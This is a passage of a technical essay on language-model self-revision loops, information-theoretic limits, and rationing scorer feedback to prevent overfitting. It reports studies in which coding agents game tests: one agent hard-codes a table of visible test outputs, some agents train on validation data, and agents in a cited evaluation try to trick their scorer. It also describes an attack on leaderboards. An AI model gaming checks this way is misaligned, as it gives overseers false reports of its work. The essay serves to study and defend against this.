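Tao and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about an answer without external information. They express their results as an "information gain" in bits, which for the explanations is the change in the log probability the model gives the correct answer. As they acknowledge, this only restates accuracy. A gain of zero bits means accuracy did not change, but doesn't explain why.

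The human results also count against this explanation. People improved with no more outside information than the models received, so a lack of outside information can't be the whole reason that the models failed. The evidence for people is weaker, however. Tao and colleagues report no control in which people answered again without seeing an earlier answer, and the averages may include people who reviewed someone else's answer, which is outside information.

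Another test supplied one bit per question by telling the model whether its first answer was right. GPT-4o's accuracy on the explanations rose to 86.5%, from 79.1% when it revised without this feedback. It corrected 33.4% of its wrong answers, close to the 33.3% expected from ruling out the wrong option and guessing among the other three. Mistral and Llama corrected about 17%, which is worse than guessing. But the models kept at least 97% of their correct answers, so knowing which answers to leave alone accounted for much of the benefit.

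### A study in which it works

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* that models improve with their own feedback. They gave eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 20 attempts at each problem and showed them all their earlier attempts. The models received no comments in one condition and commented on their own attempts in another. In a third, they were told whether each answer was correct or, for programming, how their code did on public tests.

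| Test | No feedback | Own feedback | Correctness or test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 89.1% |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 65.2% | 67.5% | 79.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 72.6% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| LiveBench (programming) | 60.2% | 69.9% | 75.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 80.0% | 81.0% | 99.5% |
| EvaLearn (learning from a series of problems) | 44.9% | 51.7% | 57.1% |

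On average, models scored 66.8% without feedback, about 71% with their own feedback and 79.3% with outside feedback. Each figure is the best score over 20 iterations, not the score of the last attempt. Finding the best iteration requires the correct answers, so choosing one of the 20 can add at most 4.3 bits of outside information, even in the condition without feedback.

Selecting the best round can by itself raise scores considerably. AIME has 30 questions. If a model had an independent 80% chance on each question in every round, its best round out of 20 would average about 92% without the model learning anything. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that sees its earlier answers often repeats them, so the true inflation is probably smaller. The differences between the three conditions are more reliable than the scores because all three were selected the same way, though they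 may not have benefited equally, since a condition whose scores vary more from round to round gains more from picking the best. The size of the advantage from own feedback is also uncertain, because on AIME it is 4.4 points here but 9.7 in a second table in the paper.

Elimination explains the 99.5% on GPQA. Each question has four options, so a model told whether each answer is correct can find the right one within four attempts, even if it knows no science.

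Elimination would not work on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Tu and colleagues also tested AIME with feedback that was always "incorrect", whatever the model answered. GPT-5 mini's best score was 91.7% with this constant message and 93.0% with true verdicts, so the information in the verdicts made little difference for this model. For o4-mini, the best score was 83.3% when the message was always "incorrect" and 73.3% when it was always "correct". Neither message carries information, so the ten-point difference must come from how the model reacts to the wording or from chance, since ten points on AIME is only three questions. On GPQA, "correct" gave the better result.

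On BrowseComp-Plus, a test whose questions require searching through documents, most models did worse with their own feedback than with none. This fits the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which observes that a model's own criticism cannot identify information the model lacks. The survey adds that revision tends to make answers worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote them.

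The two studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. Tao and colleagues used mostly older models, asked for explanations of one or two sentences, and compared one revision with one fresh answer. In a longer test of up to five passes on the explanations, almost all of the change came in the first revision. Tu and colleagues used models trained to reason at length on problems where a long solution can contain a mistake that a second look might find. In both conditions they compared, the model could see its earlier attempts.

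### When another round helps

A simple formula shows how the same loop can help in one case and hurt in another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe a model's revisions by two rates. One is the probability k that it keeps a correct answer, and the other is the probability f that it fixes a wrong one. If A is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy afterwards is kA + f(1 − A). When the rates stay constant, the accuracy after t rounds is

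$$A_t=L-(k-f)^t\,(L-A_0),\qquad L=\frac{f}{1-k+f}.$$

The accuracy approaches L wherever it starts. With k = 95% and f = 20%, L is 80%. A model that starts at 70% reaches about 78% after five rounds, while one that starts at 90% falls to about 82% because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to get wrong.

The formula follows from the assumption of constant rates, so the test is whether the rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and found that the predicted curve closely matched five rounds of revision on eight sets of questions. Their models answered the question again given only the latest answer, so a loop that keeps the whole history might behave differently.

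The formula also makes precise the claim that revision is only re-generation. If a model ignores its earlier answer, it is equally likely to be right whether that answer was right or wrong. Then k = f = L, and accuracy does not change after the first answer. Revision helps only if seeing the earlier answer makes the model more likely to keep a right answer or correct a wrong one than it would be if it started afresh.

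A model's earlier mistakes can also mislead it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gradually declined as it revised its answers. Taking a majority vote among independent answers from the same model steadily improved accuracy.

Voting doesn't use outside information either, but its extra computation can change the output probabilities a great deal. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the most common of 101 answers is right about 99% of the time. Voting makes the right answer about 2.5 times as likely with zero bits of feedback. If the model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes that answer nearly certain instead.

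### Training on coin tosses

*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports an even larger change without information about which answers are correct, though during training rather than revision. In its experiments, coin tosses decided which answers to arithmetic problems earned a reward.

One experiment compared two versions of OLMo-2, an open language model. One version came from the end of its main pre-training, and the other had trained on five billion further tokens of more specialized text. Both then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run out of 16, while the earlier version's rose from 2.5% to 9.5% in its best run. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

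The best run accounts for most of the later version's average gain, which was only 4.5 percentage points over the 16 runs and would have been about 0.4 without that run. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, and choosing one of 16 can add as much as four bits of information. When the later version trained on answers it had written itself, the average gain was 13.7 points, and the best run ended at 57%. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

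The instruction in the prompt also mattered. In another test, the problems consisted of random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run when the tokens followed the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

Swapping the rewarded and unrewarded answers reverses the push on the weights, and a fair coin makes both assignments equally likely, so the average push is zero. In any single run, however, the pushes need not cancel, which is why the runs vary so much. The likely directions of the pushes depend on the model and the prompts. A model that can already do the arithmetic, but rarely does it in its written answers, may by chance be pushed into doing so. The improvement could also be superficial, such as a more reliable way of writing out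 answers.

### Information and computation

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Because the number determines its prime factors, anyone who knows it has zero bits of uncertainty about them in Shannon's theory, the standard mathematical account of information. But a person who hasn't done the division doesn't know the factors, and ten minutes with a pencil would change what they write. *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes the same distinction for mathematics problems in general, saying that the question already determines the answer and that training can change the model's ability to extract it.

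This probably reconciles most of these results. Let p* be the true probabilities of the possible answers given the question, and p the model's probabilities. The average surprisal of the right answer under the model, called the *cross-entropy*, has two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y)\;=\;H(p^*)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

The first part of the cross-entropy is the uncertainty that remains given the question, and only outside information can reduce it. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For 8,051, the first part is zero. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 25%, its cross-entropy is two bits. Both bits are in the second part, so computation alone can remove them.

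Tao and colleagues measure cross-entropy, and their principle that a model needs external information to reduce its uncertainty applies only to its first part. The principle therefore doesn't rule out improvement on a question that determines its own answer, but improvement isn't guaranteed either. The explanations task also has determined answers, and revision didn't help there, presumably because the models did no useful new computation.

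*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples. AlphaZero, which learned games such as Go by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a learning procedure. Both have short descriptions, so by the usual measures the trained system contains almost no additional information, although it plays better than any person. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random to an observer with limited computing power, though an observer with unlimited power could work it out.

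Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer's computing power. Their measure, *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure the observer can learn from data, excluding whatever still looks random to it. Computation can increase epiplexity. Their experiments concern training data, though, so they support the distinction but don't show how much a revision loop can gain.

Extra computation can also help a system overoptimize. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a system that repeatedly replaces itself with a version that scores higher on a benchmark with a time limit. The benchmark score can rise from 0 to k while the number of tasks the system could solve without the limit falls from 2k to k. With k = 10, for example, the system might start by solving 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. Each new version solves one more of them in time but can no longer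 solve another at all. After ten rounds, it solves ten tasks, all within the limit. The system could run the benchmark itself, so no outside information is needed. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

The model can use computation to fix the cover letter's spelling, shorten its sentences and find contradictions with the applicant's CV, because it already has the information these tasks require, but it can't discover a particular employer's preferences this way.

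### Measuring drift from the first draft

Limiting the number of feedback bits cannot cap how far outputs drift from the first draft. For example, a loop's only instruction, fixed in advance, could be to translate the letter into French. The feedback would carry zero bits, but a French letter would go from almost impossible to almost certain in one round. The ocean idea had a less specific instruction, and its feasibility still fell from 5 to 2 after one revision. Limiting the number of rounds therefore gives no general cap either.

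The total change has two factors. For an event E that can occur in the first draft,

$$\frac{P_{\text{real}}(E)}{P_{\text{first}}(E)}\;\le\;2^{b}\times\frac{P_{\text{blind}}(E)}{P_{\text{first}}(E)}.$$

The b bits of feedback limit only the first factor. The second factor, the effect of revising without information from the scorer, can have any size. Suppose one first draft in a million contains a false degree, and revision without real feedback raises this to one in a thousand. Three bits of feedback can multiply that raised rate by at most eight, so the correct limit is eight letters in a thousand. An operator who applied the cap to the first-draft rate would wrongly expect at most eight in a million.

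An operator can estimate the second factor without the scorer by comparing first drafts with the final drafts of blind runs. The result seems to depend on the messages used in the blind run, since o4-mini scored differently when it was always told "incorrect" than when it was always told "correct". It also depends on what counts as the first draft. A reasoning model may write and correct several versions in its private reasoning, so some of the drift from revision may happen before the first visible draft.

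Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem, because its blind run has the same distribution as a first draft.

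## Whether rationing feedback prevents overfitting to the scorer

Many scorers use a sample. A program's score may be its accuracy on 5,000 hidden examples, while its designers care about its accuracy on all the examples it will ever be run on. If the 5,000 are a random sample of those, the score is reliable for any program written without knowledge of the sample. But a model that keeps revising its program to raise the score can overfit to the sample.

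A feedback budget works well against this problem because the blind probability of the bad event is known, and it can be extremely small. On 100,000 random examples, the score of a program written blindly will be off by more than six percentage points less than once in 10³¹² tries. Even 1,000 bits of feedback, which can multiply that probability by about 10³⁰¹, leave it negligible. Bertran and colleagues use this argument for their research agents. With b bits of feedback and n hidden examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

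$$|\text{hidden score}-\text{true accuracy}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table gives this margin in percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Bits of feedback | 100 hidden examples | 5,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 60.4 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 26.4 | 5.9 |

What matters is the number of bits per hidden example. Two mechanisms from 2015 keep that number low while still answering many questions.

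### Answering from the training set

Dwork and colleagues first show how easily a hidden sample can mislead. They generated data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every point by a coin toss. They split the data into a training set and a *holdout*, the hidden sample for checking results, with 10,000 points in each. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation, and built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote of up to 500 of them. No classifier can truly beat 50% on coin tosses, but this one scored over 63% on both sets.

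About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass both checks by luck. Each leans toward the holdout's labels by only about 0.015 standard deviations, but together they shift the total vote by a third of its standard deviation, which is enough to produce the 63% figure.

Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout.
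2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, Thresholdout returns the training result. The analyst could have computed that anyway, so the only news is that the two roughly agree, which is one bit.
3. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random. The noise hides the influence of any single example, which limits max-information even when an answer has many digits.

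With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout in the coin-toss experiment, and its reported accuracy was off by up to about 0.04. When 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them count against the budget. But the constants are large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and answers within ten percentage points of the truth, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout examples at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

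### Releasing only clear improvements

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a mechanism for machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their error rate on hidden data. The mechanism compares each submission's error rate with the last one it released. If the new rate is lower by more than a set step η, the mechanism releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the last released rate.

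Few transcripts are possible under this rule. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, and each release lowers it by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η releases. Anyone who knows when they happened and what they were can reconstruct everything the entrant saw. Blum and Hardt show that for k submissions this takes at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}\ \text{bits}.$$

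With a step of 0.05, the Ladder reveals at most 358 bits over 1,000 submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard that shows five decimal places could reveal about 16,600. Another 9,000 submissions would raise the Ladder's maximum by only 73 bits, but the ordinary leaderboard's by about 150,000.

A smaller step makes the leaderboard more precise but allows more releases. Ignoring logarithms, the number of bits is about 1/η, so the sampling error is about √(1/(ηn)). The best compromise makes this equal to η, which gives a step of about n^(−1/3). With the logarithms restored, the Ladder's error is at most of order

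$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With k submissions and n hidden labels, no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can cause an error of order √(k/n) by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above half, and combining them by majority vote. With 1,000 guesses and 4,000 hidden labels, the combined entry scores about 61% even though it is no better than guessing. Under the Ladder, the attacker learns only from guesses that beat the previous record, and 1,000 random guesses set no more than seven or eight records on average.

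Blum and Hardt also recomputed the leaderboard of a real competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ranking hardly changed. This is evidence that the Ladder distorts rankings little, but it doesn't show that the competition needed the Ladder, since the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting.

### Research agents on a budget

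Bertran and colleagues ran the most direct test of rationing. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, ranging from census records to image generation, and compared one-bit feedback, a version of the Ladder, with full validation scores. The agents given one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on all eight. On the five classification tasks, the validation scores differed from results on fresh data by at most 1.9 percentage points, within the guaranteed margins.

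However, the agents that saw full scores did not overfit either, even over several hundred attempts, so rationing had no overfitting to prevent. Bertran and colleagues suggest that good strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. When they summarized a strategy in 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had no validation access, the new agent matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

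In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did find overfitting in a self-improvement experiment, though it had little effect on the final result. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a forest-cover classifier in each of 200 rounds. Their method, REUSE, returns only the accepted change, if any, to the model, and sets the evidence threshold for acceptance high enough to allow for every possible history of such decisions. The table shows results over 30 runs with 2,000 hidden examples. An acceptance counts as false if the change did not help on separate data.

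| Acceptance rule | True gain (points) | False acceptances | Overstatement of gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 19% | 0.43 |
| Error allowance split evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 0% | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0% | 0.05 |

REUSE eliminated the false acceptances, but the classifier ended up no better than under the simplest rule, so most of the false acceptances must have done little harm. REUSE did much better than the even split, probably because it allows more risk in early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

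*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that scores overstated accuracy much more when they were based on fewer questions. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 generations, and the loop kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. In the main study, the model's examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the fixed set influenced the result only through these choices. Each generation could keep the current version or one of the four rewrites, so the choices conveyed at most 46 bits in total. The final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions in the set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The limit on bits was the same in both cases, so whether 46 bits is few enough to limit overfitting depends on the size of the question set.

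### Coding agents that can read their tests

Programmers increasingly give an agent a specification and a set of tests and let it revise its program until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing tests can be trusted. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining database tables. Hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would, but require nothing beyond the specification. The main measure is the gap between the share of visible tests a program passes and the share of hidden tests it passes.

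Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden results varied widely. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points on some tasks over 25,000 lines. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated them.

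One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

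Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but part of it may arise because combining features is harder, in which case even a program written without any tests might do better on the easier visible set.

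In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues include an earlier version of the study, which compared a proxy with a more realistic measure on two benchmarks. On KernelBench, agents tried to speed up small routines for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the routine alone, and the realistic measure was the training speed of a complete model that used it. In 73.8% of cases, only the proxy improved. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the proxy was the score on a subset of the test cases, and the realistic measure was the score on the full set. Only the proxy improved in 46.8% of attempts.

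These figures are not rates of cheating, because a real speedup can be easy to miss in the overall time. Doubling the speed of a routine that takes up 1% of training time saves only half a percent. The increase in the gap over time is stronger evidence of overfitting. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after 100.

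Longer loops therefore widened the gap, but the additional feedback may not be the cause, because each step also added another attempt and more computation. Neither study varied how much the scorer reported while keeping the number of steps fixed. Zhao and colleagues did vary the number and difficulty of the visible tests. Adding tests of combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. More feedback can reduce overoptimization if it covers something the scorer did not previously measure.

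### What a budget requires

Coarser scores reduce the number of bits in the feedback the most. SpecBench has 93 hidden tests per task on average, so an agent that submitted 100 programs and saw every test result could receive up to 9,300 bits. Reporting only the number of passes reduces this to about 655 bits, and reporting only whether each program beat the previous best reduces it to 100. If the loop must also stop at the seventh improvement, about 30 bits remain. Running fewer rounds lowers all these figures.

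Even 30 bits of feedback are too many for so few tests, because the guaranteed margin is 36 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 4,900 tests. The tests would also have to be a random sample of the situations that matter, but programmers usually choose tests by hand.

The tests must also stay hidden. An agent that can read 59 tests, the average number visible in SpecBench, receives far more information than 59 verdicts would provide. If each test has 100 tokens at one bit per token, the agent receives 5,900 bits before its first attempt. The agent could build the compiler's table of stored answers only because it could read the test programs.

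Finally, the budget must cover every channel through which information can reach the agent. Bertran and colleagues enforced this with software that kept the validation data out of the agents' workspace. When they instead gave agents the data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than results on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 report by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how it scored them and to trick the scorer.

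Agents can also pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. If 1,000 agents can share their results, a separate feedback budget for each one therefore gives little protection, and the limit has to apply to the group's total.

A budget that meets all these conditions still protects only against the quirks of a sample, not against flaws in the scorer, such as the cover-letter grader's high marks for copied phrases. The visible database tests had such a flaw because they checked features one at a time, and no number of such tests can show whether the features work together.

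### What a budget costs

Bandit theory predicts higher regret when feedback carries few bits, but the measured effect depends on what else the model can learn from. An agent that can test its ideas on practice data needs the hidden score only to confirm them. The research agents did no worse with one bit per attempt, but they also had training data to experiment with, and the model in REUSE had 20,000 development examples.

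Small improvements are harder to detect under a budget. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10% of examples, and REUSE has 2,000 hidden examples and a 5% error allowance. In the first round, a change must be about 2.7 percentage points better to pass reliably. By round 100, after three acceptances, it must be about 6 points better, because many more histories are possible. A long series of one-point improvements would not be detected.

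Hu and Tang tested stricter acceptance rules and found that none reliably improved complete runs. On a question-classification task with 16 selection questions, runs using a standard significance test missed most of the available improvement. They ended 7.4 points below runs using the simple rule for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger one. Hu and Tang suggest checking the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop never uses for selection. This corrects the average overstatement without restricting the search, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

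Hiding tests from coding agents also hurts their performance. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents extended a program through a series of requests. Letting them see the tests from earlier requests raised pass rates by four to five percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. With these tests, the agents could see when a change broke existing behaviour and learn names and conventions that later tests relied on.

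A source without access to the hidden tests can provide some of the lost help. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to find bugs using only the problem statement, the program and its own experiments. They tested it on problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that limits entrants to 50 submissions per problem. Under that limit, the expected score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 335 points with the official judge's feedback to 385 with Arbiter's diagnoses, above the threshold for a gold medal.

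Arbiter's diagnoses contain no information about the particular hidden tests, so they use none of the budget. But Arbiter is also a scorer, and it misjudged about 13% of the programs in a separate test. A model that revises until Arbiter approves could learn to exploit those errors, and limiting the official judge's feedback would not prevent this.
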